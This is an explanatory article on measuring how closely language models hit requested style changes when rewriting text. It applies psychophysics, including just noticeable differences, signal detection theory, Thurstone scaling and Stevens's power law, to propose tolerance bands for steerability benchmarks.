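# Setting steering precision targets by the differences people can perceive

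## What does it mean for a language model to miss a steering target?

Steerability is how reliably a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT or Claude, produces output that matches what the user asked for. Users often ask a model to make existing text shorter, warmer, or less formal. The model may change the text in the right direction but by too much or too little. How much this matters depends partly on whether the reader notices.

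Suppose a user gives a model a 600-word news article and asks it to "make this slightly easier to read". The article is at a ninth-grade reading level (roughly that of a fourteen-year-old American), and the user has eighth grade in mind. The model returns a 450-word version at grade 6.5. Lowering the reading level by two and a half grades instead of one is miscalibration, which means changing the requested attribute by too much or too little. The model also cut 150 words, and this unrequested change in another attribute is called a side effect. To compare the two errors, researchers represent the request and the output as points in a goal-space, whose axes are measured text attributes. The miss is the gap between the two points.

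Hardly any rewrite lands exactly on a target such as grade 8.0, so an evaluation needs a tolerance band, the range around a target within which an output counts as on target. One candidate for the band's width is the just noticeable difference (JND) from psychology, the smallest difference people detect at a stated rate, here 75% correct when they must choose between two options. If readers cannot tell grade 8 from grade 7.8, separating them in a benchmark serves little purpose.

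*What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) defines steerability as whether a user with a specific goal can get an output that satisfies it, rather than as a distance. Under this definition, the user judges whether the output succeeds. A distance is easier to compute and to break into components, but someone then has to decide how large a distance counts as a miss.

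### Measuring the miss

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, built the geometric version in most detail, for the task of rewriting a text. Their goal-space has four axes, and a fixed rule computes each one. Reading difficulty is the Flesch-Kincaid grade, an estimate of US school grade from two averages:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

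They measured formality with the Heylighen-Dewaele score, which rises with the share of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles and falls with the share of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections. They measured lexical diversity with MTLD, the average number of words before repetition pushes the ratio of distinct words to total words below a threshold, generally 0.72. Length is the word count. They preferred fixed rules to a trained grader because a reader of the results could not tell the grader's mistakes from the model's.

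Grades and word counts have different units, so Chang and colleagues put all four attributes on a common scale. They took 8,303 texts (news stories, Reddit posts, chapters of novels, television material), dropped the lowest and highest 2.5% of values for each attribute, and rescaled the remaining range to run from 0 to 1. Values below that range count as 0, and values above it count as 1. The last column below is calculated from their ranges by division.

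| Attribute | Measure | Raw value at 0 | Raw value at 1 | A step of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading difficulty | Flesch-Kincaid grade | 2.8 | 12.9 | 1.0 grade |
| Formality | Heylighen-Dewaele score | 40.4 | 69.1 | 2.9 points |
| Lexical diversity | MTLD | 44.8 | 128.5 | 8.4 points |
| Length | Words | 78 | 1,509 | 143 words |

A step of 0.1 is thus measured relative to the spread of that collection of texts, and it may not feel the same to readers on two different axes, or at two places on one axis. For example, adding 143 words counts as the same step on the scale whether it more than doubles a 100-word note or lengthens a 1,400-word article by about a tenth.

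Write s for the source text's position, t for the target and o for the output. The requested move is t − s and the actual move is o − s. Chang and colleagues define three quantities:

steering error = length of (t − o)

miscalibration = length of the part of (t − o) that lies along the requested move ÷ length of the requested move

orthogonality = length of the part of (t − o) at right angles to the requested move ÷ length of the actual move

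Steering error is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the target and the output. Miscalibration is the shortfall or overshoot as a fraction of the change the user requested, so 0 is perfect and a model that returns the text unchanged scores 1. Orthogonality measures side effects as the proportion of the model's movement that is perpendicular to the requested change, which equals the sine of the angle between the two.

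For the news article, the request was to lower the difficulty by one grade, about 0.10 on the scale. The output's difficulty fell by 0.25 and its length by 0.10. Miscalibration is 1.5 because the overshoot was one and a half times the requested change. Orthogonality is 0.39, and the steering error is 0.18. Miscalibration and orthogonality have different denominators, and a model can improve on both while its total distance from the target barely changes.

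### How far models miss

The main test set has 64 source texts with 32 goals each, or 2,048 requests. Every goal changes three of the four attributes by 0.1 to 0.7 each and holds the fourth fixed. Chang and colleagues weighted the choice of texts to cover goal-space evenly and drew the goals at random, so unusual combinations such as "more formal but shorter" get as much weight as common ones such as "more formal and longer". A template turned each goal into English, adding "slightly" to changes under 0.2 and "much" to changes over 0.5. In the main runs, the prompt also forbade any other change, even if the result sounded unnatural.

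The models date from 2023 to 2025. Llama3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, had a median steering error of 0.452, against 0.770 for a baseline that picks attribute levels at random. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a median error of 0.429. An error of 0.452 spread equally over the four axes would be about 0.23 on each, or 2.3 school grades, 6.5 points of formality, 19 points of diversity and 320 words. The conversion is rough because Chang and colleagues group values into coarse bins before scoring them, but misses of that size would be hard to dismiss as measurement noise.

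Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change, with a median miscalibration of 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama3.1 and 0.667 for the 8-billion one, but their side effects were hardly smaller. Even the best model on side effects, Llama3.3-70B, had a median orthogonality of 0.718. This corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, which means the text moved about as far in unrequested directions as in the requested one. Some of the unrequested movement follows a pattern. When asked for harder text, with no mention of formality, Llama3.3-70B tended to make the text more formal too. Its median steering error was 0.535 when a request ran against that tendency (harder but less formal, for example) and 0.404 when the two changes pointed the same way.

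Rewording the prompt reduced miscalibration a little, but side effects remained severe. Generating several rewrites and keeping the one nearest the target worked better. With four attempts per request, the small Llama3.1-8B reached a score of 0.404, lower than every model's single-attempt score in the study. So the model can produce better rewrites but rarely does, and each doubling of attempts improved the score by at most 0.031.

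Chang and colleagues then trained Llama3.1-8B by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a higher reward, in this case for a smaller steering error. They used only two attributes, difficulty and formality, and asked the model to change only one of them, so the results can't be compared with the earlier ones. Mean steering error fell from 0.300 to 0.119 and mean miscalibration from 0.986 to 0.294. (The 0.300 comes from the conference version, published in March 2026. The preprint's table gives 0.210, identical to its entry for the best of 128 attempts.) Mean orthogonality did not improve, going from 0.147 to 0.160.

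The untrained model's side-effect scores look better than they should because it returned the source text word for word in 135 of 1,024 cases, and a copy has no side effects. Training ended the copying. It also narrowed the orthogonality gap from 0.114 to 0.005 between easy requests, which go with the difficulty-formality habit, and hard requests, which go against it. This was mostly because scores on the easy requests got worse (0.216 to 0.322), while scores on the hard ones barely changed (0.330 to 0.317).

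In one example, the trained model was asked to make a celebrity news story much more informal and change nothing else. Its rewrite is full of "like", "totally" and "you know", and the formality score fell from 56.7 to 39.4. But the filler lengthened the average sentence from 23 to 33 words, which raised the Flesch-Kincaid grade from 9.9 to 12.6. By that measure, the side effect is nearly three grades. Nobody asked readers, but they might well find the chatty version no harder than the original, or easier.

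The closest thing to such a check in the study used a model, Llama3.1-8B, to compare originals with rewrites and pick the one that was harder, longer, more formal or more varied. Its choices agreed with the direction of the formulas 84% of the time for length, 73% for both difficulty and formality, and 67% for lexical diversity, compared with about 50% for guessing. The formulas therefore track something another model can detect, but these results don't show how large a difference must be for a person to notice it.

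### The tolerance already in the scores

A user who writes "slightly" has not named a number, so it would be unfair to fault a model for missing one. Chang and colleagues therefore sort the requested and actual changes into bins, with cut points at 0, 0.2 and 0.5 in each direction, and compute the scores from the bins instead of the raw positions. If both changes fall in the same bin, the model has made no error on that attribute.

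This is a wide tolerance band. For the news article, any output from just below grade 9 down to grade 7 counts as "slightly easier". The middle bin spans 0.3, which is three grades or about 430 words. The "much" bin runs from 0.5 to the end of the scale, so it can span five grades or more than 700 words. The experimenters set the cut points in the prompt template, deciding which changes to call "slightly" and which to call "much". These may be sensible guesses about usage, but no reader helped set them. Chang and colleagues also expect some miscalibration to remain, because a model may attach different magnitudes to the two words.

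Suppose a user asks for a change of 0.1 (one grade) in the difficulty of a text, and the model misses by 0.05 (half a grade). Another user asks for a change of 0.6 (six grades), and the model misses by 0.3 (three grades). The raw formula gives both a miscalibration of 0.5, because each miss is half the requested change. If the JND for difficulty were 0.08, a number invented for this example, the half-grade miss would be smaller than the JND, while the three-grade miss would be almost four times the JND. Readers who compared each output with a perfect one would reliably notice only the three-grade miss.

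With the bins, the picture changes again, and not always for the better:

- The miss of 0.05 disappears, because 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 all fall in the "slightly" bin. Here the bins agree with the hypothetical readers.
- If the model undershoots the larger request and moves the text by 0.3, the output falls in the middle bin and counts as a miss. The readers would agree with that too.
- If it overshoots by the same amount and moves the text by 0.9, the output stays in the "much" bin. An error of three grades counts as nothing.
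- A request for 0.19 that produces 0.21 crosses a cut point and counts as a miss, though the error is a quarter of the supposed JND.

The target's position within its bin determines the outcome in the last two cases. A band of any width centred on each target would avoid this fault.

A real user rarely has the perfect rewrite to compare with the model's output, but does have the original. If the user asks for a change of 0.1 and the model moves the text by 0.05, the result may be indistinguishable from both the ideal rewrite and the original, so the model will seem to the user to have ignored the request. The miscalibration formula partly captures this by dividing by the size of the request. That is reasonable to measure, but it is different from how visible the miss is.

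### Newer benchmarks, newer models

The framework's code is public in MLD3's repository *Measuring the steerability of large language models*, which lists three more model families as tried (Gemma3, Phi4 and Mistral3) but gives no scores for them. Later benchmarks use different tasks and measures, so their scores can't be added to the series above, but they show what else can count as hitting a target.

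The loosest criterion is whether a model's outputs fall in the requested order. Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, asked models of 11 to 14 billion parameters for five levels of humour, formality, politeness and other qualities, had GPT-4.1 compare the outputs in pairs, and checked whether the resulting ranking matched the requested one. When the models had only one quality to control, the match was often close to perfect; for formality in stories, Gemma-12B reached a rank correlation of 1.00. Adding a second quality usually weakened the match. Gemma-12B's rank correlation for clarity in stories fell from 0.92 to 0.35 when the prompt also specified a level of politeness. Rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the steps between levels, so five outputs in the right order get a perfect score even if the differences are too small for anyone to perceive.

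Other groups do score amounts. *GenCtrl*, a toolkit that Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues at Apple published in January 2026, asked models for stories at a given formality between 0 and 1, as rated by a trained scorer. It stated a tolerance of 0.1, which the experimenters chose themselves. Without examples in the prompt, Qwen's 14-billion-parameter model missed by about 0.25 on average, where random formality levels would miss by 0.33. The smaller Qwen3-4B did much better with five examples and five rounds of feedback. Its median error was 0.09, which is just inside the tolerance but would have fallen outside a tolerance of 0.05. The models still overshot even though the feedback gave them both the requested score and the score they had just produced.

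The smallest errors come from a method that bypasses the prompt. *Activation steering* adds a signal to the model's internal activity while it writes, and *Persona Dosing* (September 2026) calibrates the strength of that signal to reach trait intensities of 20, 40, 60 and 80. For sycophancy in a Qwen model, the averages were 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5. Across seven traits, the mean error was 6.1 points for a Llama model, 6.2 for Qwen and 4.7 for Gemma. These figures cover only the requests that calibration showed to be reachable, which were 22 of 28 for Llama, 20 for Qwen and 14 for Gemma, so Gemma's lower error leaves out half of its requests. The figures are also averages over many questions, and a single answer can be further off. It is unknown whether a reader could tell a 37 from a 40.

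*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), a broader benchmark from March covering language features, sentiment and personality, reports that control gets steadily worse as requests become more specific. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), from October, examines side effects, but uses the term for losses in fluency, general ability and safety, whereas Chang and colleagues use it for movement along another stylistic axis.

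Only one of these evaluations began with people looking at the outputs. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (Panigrahi and August, 2026) tested a chat interface with 16 participants, most of them with a research background. A slider with five positions set the complexity of each answer, from one for a college student to one for a senior researcher, and GPT-5 mini wrote all five versions. Thirteen participants liked having the control, but ten wanted the levels to be more distinct, and six felt little difference between neighbouring positions at the ends of the slider.

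Panigrahi and August suspected that the levels did not always rise in complexity, and tested this on 98 scientific questions with models from late 2025. The best of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, increased the share of unfamiliar words at every step for 46% of the questions. This is far above chance, since five values in random order would rise at every step only once in 120 times, but the model still failed on more than half of the questions. So some neighbouring levels probably felt alike because complexity fell when it should have risen. Others may have felt alike because it rose too little to notice. Comments from 16 people using a slider aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. That would require showing readers pairs of texts with a known difference and counting how often they get the order right.

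## How do psychologists measure the smallest difference a person can notice?

Counting how often people put two things in the right order is one of the oldest techniques in experimental psychology. Psychophysics, the field that developed around it, studies how physical quantities such as weight or brightness relate to what people perceive. Its founders worked with weights, lines and musical tones. Their methods also work for text, though text is much harder to experiment with.

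### Weber's fraction and Fechner's logarithm

In the 1830s the Leipzig anatomist Ernst Heinrich Weber reported in *Ueber den Tastsinn* ("On the Sense of Touch") that under the best conditions people could tell a weight of 15 ounces from one of 14. He found that the smallest noticeable difference grew in proportion to the weight, so near 30 ounces the same person would need a difference of about two ounces. A good judge could just tell a line of 101 millimetres from one of 100. People missed a difference of a fraction of a millimetre at that length but easily saw it between lines of about 4 millimetres.

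Dividing the JND by the starting level gives the Weber fraction, here about 7% for weights and 1% for lines. Under Weber's law, this fraction stays the same as the starting level changes. If people's perception of text length followed this law, a fair tolerance band would be a percentage of the target, not a fixed number of words as on Chang and colleagues' scale.

Gustav Theodor Fechner, in *Elements of Psychophysics* (1860), used Weber's finding to build a scale of sensation. Suppose that increasing a stimulus by a given small proportion always adds the same small amount to the sensation:

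change in sensation = K × (change in stimulus ÷ stimulus)

Adding up these small changes, starting from the weakest stimulus a person can detect, gives a logarithm:

sensation = k × log(stimulus ÷ weakest detectable stimulus)

For example, going from 10 to 11, from 100 to 110, or from 1,000 to 1,100 adds 0.041 to the base-10 logarithm each time, so all three steps should feel equally large. (A century later S. S. Stevens argued for a power law instead.)

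*The Fechnerian Idea* (Dzhafarov and Colonius, 2011) shows that neither of Fechner's two derivations uses JNDs, although he is commonly said to have assumed that every JND feels the same size. Both derivations start from the principle that the felt difference between two stimuli depends only on their ratio. Setting a tolerance band doesn't require knowing whether JNDs feel equally large, because finding a JND only takes a count of correct answers. Fechner also knew that Weber's law has limits, and held that his methods would still work where it fails. An attribute without a constant Weber fraction still has a JND, but the experimenter has to measure it at several levels.

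### Why a threshold is a point on a curve

When two weights are almost identical, people pick the heavier one about half the time, as they would by guessing. As the difference grows, the proportion of correct answers rises smoothly towards 100%. This curve, called the psychometric function, has no point at which people suddenly begin to notice the difference. In the 1880s, Charles Sanders Peirce and Joseph Jastrow tested very small differences in weight, presented in random order. They found that people answered correctly more often than chance even when the difference was too faint for them to be aware of, and concluded that no difference was too small to affect people's judgments.

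A JND is therefore a point on the curve that researchers choose by convention. In a choice between two options, 75% correct is halfway between guessing (50%) and perfect performance. Other percentages are possible, and Fechner defined the JND as the smallest difference that people always judge correctly. Dzhafarov and Colonius point out that researchers can make the Weber fraction as small as they like by choosing a percentage close enough to 50, so a reported JND means little without its percentage.

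### Finding the point

The method of constant stimuli traces the whole curve relating accuracy to the size of the difference. An experimenter might pair a grade-8 text with versions at grades 8.5, 9, 9.5, 10 and 11, show the pairs many times in random order, and plot the proportion of correct answers at each difference. A curve fitted through the points gives the difference at which people are right 75% of the time. The method is thorough but wastes many trials on pairs that are far too easy or nearly impossible to tell apart.

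An adaptive staircase concentrates trials near the threshold. It begins with an easy pair and adjusts the difference based on the person's answers. Under a common rule, the difference shrinks by one step after two correct answers in a row and grows by one step after any wrong answer. The staircase settles where both moves are equally likely. The chance of two correct answers in a row is then one half, so the chance of a single correct answer is √0.5, or about 71%. To settle at 75%, the experimenter can shrink the difference by one step after every correct answer and enlarge it by three after every wrong one, since 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 × 3.

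Bayesian versions re-estimate the threshold from all the answers so far and place the next trial there, so a moment's inattention affects them less. All of these procedures need a stimulus ready at whatever level comes next. An experimenter can produce a slightly fainter tone immediately, but someone working with texts has to write the versions beforehand and check their levels.

The experimenter also has to decide what to ask. When asked whether they notice a difference, some people say yes on the faintest suspicion and others only when they are certain. A two-way forced choice avoids much of this problem. The participant must say which of two texts is harder and may not call them equal, so every answer is either right or wrong, and caution no longer helps or hurts.

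### Signal and noise

Signal detection theory explains why the curve rises gradually. Engineers developed it in the 1950s to describe how an observer picks out a signal from electrical noise, and psychologists soon adopted it. Applied to reading difficulty, the idea is that a text does not make exactly the same impression every time. A grade-9 text may seem like grade 8 on one occasion and grade 10 on another. The simplest version of the theory assumes that these impressions follow a bell curve around the text's true level. The standard deviation of that curve is the noise, and the measure of how well someone can tell two texts apart is called d′ ("d-prime"):

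d′ = difference between the two levels ÷ noise

In a forced choice the reader compares two impressions, and both are noisy. If their errors are independent and equally large, the noise in the comparison is √2 times the noise in one impression. The reader answers correctly whenever the harder text happens to make the harder impression, so

proportion correct = Φ(d′ ÷ √2)

where Φ, the normal cumulative function, gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. To reach 75%, the number in the brackets must be 0.674, which makes d′ about 0.95.

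Suppose the noise in a reader's impressions of difficulty is 1.2 grade levels, an invented figure. The JND is then 0.95 × 1.2, or about 1.1 grade levels. The same formula gives the rest of the curve.

| Difference in grades | d′ | Expected correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 62% |
| 1.0 | 0.83 | 72% |
| 1.1 | 0.95 | 75% |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 81% |
| 2.5 | 2.08 | 93% |

The user who wanted a grade-9 article brought down to grade 8 received one at grade 6.5. Shown that output beside a perfect grade-8 version, this reader would pick out the easier text 81% of the time. Shown it beside the original, which is 2.5 grades harder, the reader would do so 93% of the time. The one-grade change the user requested is slightly smaller than the JND, so even a perfect rewrite would seem easier than the original in only 72% of comparisons.

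The JND depends heavily on the chosen percentage. For the same reader, it would be 0.4 grades at 60% correct and 2.2 grades at 90%. Measuring it precisely also takes many judgments. With 100 answers at one difference, a proportion near 75% has a standard error of about four percentage points, which corresponds to nearly a quarter of a grade on this curve.

### Measuring d′ for sentences

Linguists have already applied signal detection theory to acceptability, which is how natural or well formed a sentence seems to a speaker. No instrument can measure this property. *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments* (Huang and Ferreira, 2020) treats it as a percept, like loudness, with several sources of noise. A grammatical sentence can seem worse because it describes an implausible event or because its structure is hard to follow, as in "The horse raced past the barn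 fell". Judgments also vary because people misread sentences and have different experiences of the language.

In one of their examples, 20 English speakers judged nouns made by adding "-er" to a verb. According to the linguistic theory under test, words like "runner" should be acceptable and words like "arriver" should not. Participants accepted 526 of 600 words of the "runner" kind, which count as hits, and 269 of 600 of the "arriver" kind, which count as false alarms. For judgments of single items, d′ comes from converting both proportions into standard deviations with z, the inverse of Φ:

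d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms) = 1.16 − (−0.13) = 1.29

Only 71% of the answers were correct, partly because participants leaned towards saying yes. By the forced-choice formula, people with the same d′ would be right 82% of the time if they had to pick the better word from a pair. Removing the bias would raise accuracy on single words to 74%, and the rest of the improvement comes from having two words to compare. Huang and Ferreira obtained the yes and no answers by splitting seven-point ratings, and used only part of a larger dataset, so the example is better evidence for the method than for any claim about English.

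Dillon and Wagers (2019), in *Approaching gradience in acceptability with the tools of signal detection theory*, collected yes-or-no answers directly. They compared grammatical questions such as "Who do you think that the new professor is going to persuade?" with ungrammatical ones such as "Who thinks that the new professor is going to persuade?" Participants accepted the grammatical questions 237 times out of 357 and the ungrammatical ones 118 times out of 354, giving a d′ of 0.855. Adding "anyone" after the verb reverses which question is grammatical, and in those versions d′ rose to about 2.0.

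Participants also rated their confidence. From these ratings, Dillon and Wagers worked out that impressions of the grammatical sentences varied more than impressions of the ungrammatical ones, contrary to the equal-noise assumption. Correcting for this lowered the first value to 0.83. The same formula as before, Φ(0.83 ÷ √2), gives an expected proportion correct of 0.72 in a forced choice. By the 75% convention, the gap between a grammatical question and an ungrammatical one was slightly less than one JND.

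Unequal noise could also affect the JND for reading difficulty. If impressions of the easier text had a noise of 1.2 grades and those of the harder text 1.8, the JND would be about 1.5 grades instead of 1.1. A JND measured on simple news stories may therefore be too small for legal prose, even if the difficulty formula is equally accurate for both.

### Scales without a physical unit

With length or reading grade, the experimenter starts from a known difference and counts how often people get it right. Warmth has no such agreed unit. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone showed how to run the calculation backwards, from how often people place one item above another to how far apart the items must be. He used it for specimens of handwriting, and later for statements of opinion about subjects such as capital punishment. In the simplest version of his model, with equal and independent noise,

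distance from A to B = √2 × z(proportion of judgments that place B above A)

and the unit is the noise in a single impression.

Suppose people judge email B warmer than email A 75% of the time, and email C warmer than B 75% of the time. Each gap is 0.95 units, or one JND, so C should lie 1.9 units above A, and people should judge C warmer than A in 91% of direct comparisons. Comparing A and C directly therefore tests the scale. If people judge C warmer only 70% of the time, warmth may not be a single dimension, perhaps because readers judged one pair by its greeting and the other by its enthusiasm.

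The Bradley-Terry model does the same job with a slightly different curve. It gives each item a positive strength:

probability that B beats A = strength of B ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)

A 75% win rate means odds of 3 to 1. Odds multiply along the chain, so C should beat A with odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. The two models rarely differ enough to matter, so the choice between them is mostly a matter of convenience.

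Langsford, Perfors and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying sentence acceptability measures*, tried Thurstone's approach on 300 sentences. These make 44,850 possible pairs, but the model needs only a small, random share of them, because comparing a sentence with a few others also helps place it relative to all the rest. The instructions told participants that acceptability has no objective standard and that they would know it when they saw it. Someone asked which of two emails is warmer is in roughly the same position. Participants could also call two sentences equal, which a strict forced choice does not allow. The Thurstone scale and ordinary ratings were the most reliable of the six measures tested, and reached that reliability with fewer participants than the others.

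The two also agreed closely in Langsford and colleagues' data, so the ratings do not seem to have distorted the overall picture much. Dillon and Wagers warn, however, that the step from 2 to 3 on a rating scale may not equal the step from 4 to 5, so a one-point miss may mean different things at different points on the scale. A benchmark designer also can't tell from ratings alone how often people would notice a one-point difference.

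Paired comparisons also have limits. If every judge picks the same item as warmer, the formula makes the distance between the two items infinite, so the design must include pairs close enough for people to disagree. The scale has no natural zero, and the measured distance between the same two items grows when the judges are more consistent. A benchmark that scores warmth with an automatic classifier would still need an experiment to find how many points on the classifier's scale make one JND.

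### When the stimulus is a text

A weight can be made an ounce heavier without changing its shape or colour, but a text can't be made a grade harder without changing in some other way. By the Flesch-Kincaid formula, raising a text by one grade takes about 2.6 more words per sentence, or about 8.5 more syllables per 100 words. Readers may well notice one of these changes sooner than the other, in which case difficulty has at least two just-noticeable differences (JNDs). Either change can also alter the text's length or formality, and a reader who picks the right text may be responding to that instead of to difficulty.

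Control conditions can catch some of this. In another of Huang and Ferreira's examples, participants judged phrases like "the fallen leaf", where linguistic theory predicts that some verbs will work and others won't. They also judged plain sentences such as "The leaf fell", to check that the nouns and verbs weren't odd together. Participants told the two kinds of verb apart in the phrases, with a d′ of 0.85, but not in the plain sentences, where d′ was −0.16 with a 95% confidence interval that included zero. A researcher studying difficulty could similarly check whether readers who tell two versions apart by difficulty also see a difference in formality.

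Weber found that people compared two weights best when the second followed immediately after the first. To measure how the memory of an impression fades, he proposed placing 15 ounces on a hand, then 14 ounces after a delay of 3 to 20 or more seconds. A 600-word article takes two and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute, so by the end of the second version the reader is relying on a fairly old impression of the first. Short passages side by side are easier to compare, but a JND measured with two paragraphs may not hold for two whole articles.

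Order also matters. Murray and Bandomir, in *Fechner's Inner Psychophysics Viewed from Both a Herbartian and a Fechnerian Perspective*, recount that Fechner had to allow for a "time error" and a "space error" in his experiments with lifted weights. The time error came from the delay between the two weights, and the space error came from lifting with the left or the right hand. When someone reads two versions of the same article, the second could seem easier because the reader already knows the story. Suppose this makes it seem half a grade easier to the reader in the example above. At a true difference of one JND, that reader would be right 83% of the time with the easier version second and 65% with it first. Using both orders equally often brings the average to 74%, so the bias nearly cancels.

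Using unrelated texts would remove the problem of familiarity but add noise from the content. A reader may find an article on tax harder than one on football at the same measured grade. If this variation had a standard deviation of 1.6 grades and the reader's own were 1.2, the combined standard deviation would be 2.0 (the squares add), and the JND would rise from 1.1 grades to 1.9. A rewriting benchmark should use the smaller JND, since users compare versions of the same text.

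Finally, a listener can judge the same pair of tones hundreds of times, but a reader soon remembers a pair of texts and their earlier answer, so experiments with text must pool many readers and many texts. Dillon and Wagers caution that standard tests can give false positives when they don't account for who gave each judgment and about which item. Pooling can also hide real differences between people. If half the readers had a noise of 0.6 grades and the other half 1.8, their JNDs would be about 0.6 and 1.7 grades. The pooled curve would cross 75% at about 0.9 grades, and a tolerance band based on that value would be too wide for the first group and too narrow for the second.

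## How does a measured change translate into a felt one?

A reader whose JND for difficulty is 1.1 grades will notice when a text gets three grades easier, and also when it gets six grades easier. But we can't tell from the JND whether the six-grade change feels twice as large. Psychologists treat that as a separate problem, called scaling. It matters for steering because users often ask for amounts. Someone who wants a letter "half as formal" is thinking of how formal it feels, while the evaluation measures only a formality score.

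### Asking people for numbers

In the 1950s the American psychologist S. S. Stevens set out to measure sensations by asking people to put numbers on them. His method, magnitude estimation, works like this for brightness:

1. The experimenter shows a reference light, and the participant gives it any number, say 50.
2. The participant gives every later light a number in proportion. A light that seems twice as bright gets 100, and one that seems a third as bright gets about 17.
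3. The experimenter divides each answer by that person's reference number. Someone who began with 50 and someone who began with 10 are then on the same scale.
4. The experimenter averages the logarithms of the answers. On a log scale "twice" and "half" lie equally far from the reference, and a few huge numbers can't swamp the rest.
5. The experimenter plots the averages against the physical intensity of the lights.

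For one sense after another, Stevens found that the points fitted a power law:

perceived magnitude = k × stimulus^n

The constant k depends on the units, and the exponent n determines the curve's shape. On a graph with two logarithmic axes, the law is a straight line with slope n. For the length of a line, n is about 1, so a line twice as long looks twice as long. For a patch of light in the dark, n is about 0.33, so the patch needs roughly eight times the light to look twice as bright. For electric current through the fingers, n is 3.5, so 22% more current feels twice as strong.

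Fechner's logarithmic law predicts that each doubling of a stimulus feels like an equal step, but the power law does not. With an exponent of 0.5 and a k of 1, the power law gives sensations of 10, 14.1 and 20 for stimuli of 100, 200 and 400 units. Each doubling multiplies the sensation by 1.41, so the second step (5.9) feels larger than the first (4.1).

If formality had an exponent of 0.5, a text would need four times as much measured formality to seem twice as formal, because 4^0.5 = 2. Doubling the measured formality would make the text seem only 41% more formal.

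A fourfold increase in formality has to be counted from the score at which readers feel none, because the Heylighen-Dewaele score runs from 0 to 100 and a text that scores 45 can't go to 180. The same request, with the same exponent, leads to very different targets depending on where that zero point is. If it were 40, the text would have 5 points of formality and would need 20, for a score of 60. If it were 35, the text would have 10 points and would need 40, for a score of 75, which is higher than almost anything in Chang and colleagues' collection.

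### From loudness to grammar

Stevens suggested in 1975 that his method could be used outside the study of the senses. The political scientist Milton Lodge applied it in 1981 to social judgments such as prestige and merit, and found that people's estimates correlated with measurable quantities such as income. *On the Informativity of Different Measures of Linguistic Acceptability* (Weskott and Fanselow, 2011) traces this history and reports that some social scientists were not convinced.

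Ellen Gurman Bard, Dan Robertson and Antonella Sorace introduced magnitude estimation to linguistics in a 1996 article in the journal *Language*. Linguists had mostly relied on their own informal sense of which sentences sounded right. Bard and her colleagues wanted proper experiments, and they thought a five- or seven-point scale was too coarse. Someone who can answer with any positive number never has to give two different impressions the same score. They used the method to detect fine distinctions in Italian, where the choice between two auxiliary verbs depends on the class of the main verb.

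The method is difficult to apply to sentences because acceptability, unlike light, has no physical intensity to plot on the horizontal axis. Bard and her colleagues looked to cross-modal matching, in which people express the same judgment in two ways, such as a number and the length of a drawn line. Agreement between the two shows that people answer consistently, but it doesn't provide a physical measure for the horizontal axis.

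### What each extra error costs

Keller (2003), in *A Psychophysical Law for Linguistic Judgments*, proposed counting broken rules of grammar instead. He used German subordinate clauses, where the verb comes last, the subject normally comes before the objects, and pronouns normally come before full nouns. "Ich glaube, dass der Produzent dem Regisseur den Schauspieler vorschlägt" ("I believe that the producer will suggest the actor to the director") breaks none of these rules. Putting the verb straight after "dass" is one serious violation. Putting the subject after both objects counts as two violations, as does putting a pronoun after two full nouns, so a sentence could have up to five violations.

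Thirty-four native speakers took part. They practised on lines, then judged 48 sentences each against a reference sentence of medium acceptability. Half of the sentences were fillers covering the whole range from good to bad. Keller averaged the judgments for each of 24 combinations of violations and fitted this curve, where S is the number of violations:

acceptability = 2.21 − 1.21 × S^0.36

The reference sentence has a value of 1. Working through the formula gives the cost of each violation.

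| Violations | Fitted acceptability | Cost of the latest violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.21 | – |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

The first violation lowers acceptability three and a half times as much as the second, and more than the next four combined. The curve can't extend much further, because it would put acceptability below zero at the sixth violation.

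A straight line, in which every violation has the same effect, fitted less well than the power law. After adjustment for the power law's extra parameter, the correlation with the data was 0.78 for the power law and 0.67 for the line. Keller reports the difference as significant on a one-tailed test, but his t value of 1.68 is just under the usual cut-off of 1.71 for 24 degrees of freedom.

Counting violations also treats all three rules as equally serious, which they aren't. In a second version Keller gave each rule its own weight:

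acceptability = 2.25 − (1.38 × subject + 0.84 × pronoun + 3.78 × verb)^0.38

This raised the curve's adjusted correlation to 0.85, clearly above the 0.73 for a weighted straight line. In the formula, the effect of an error also depends on the rest of the sentence. A subject in second place lowers the predicted score by 1.13 if the sentence is otherwise perfect, but by only 0.21 if the verb is already in the wrong place.

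If acceptability behaved like brightness, it should have roughly the same exponent everywhere. Keller fitted the weighted formula to seven more data sets on German, Greek and English. The power law fit significantly better than a straight line in five of them, and the exponents averaged 0.36. They ranged from 0.14 to 0.83, with both extremes coming from Greek word order. A second violation of the same rule lowers acceptability a tenth as much as the first when the exponent is 0.14, and nearly four fifths as much when it is 0.83. The diminishing effect of repeated violations therefore recurs across data sets, but nobody could rely on an exponent from one construction for another, let alone for warmth or formality.

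### Averages that no single reader shares

Keller himself notes two general objections to Stevens's law. The first is that a power function is flexible enough to fit almost any steadily rising or falling curve within measurement error. The second is that averaging across people can produce a power curve that describes none of them.

To see how the second could happen, imagine 100 readers who judge every sentence as either good, worth 2, or bad, worth 0. For 60 of them, a single violation makes a sentence bad. Another 17 tolerate one violation but not two, 12 tolerate two, ten tolerate three, and the last reader tolerates four. The average rating then falls by 1.20, 0.34, 0.24 and 0.20 over the first four violations, which is almost exactly Keller's curve, even though no reader finds a sentence only slightly worse after a second violation.

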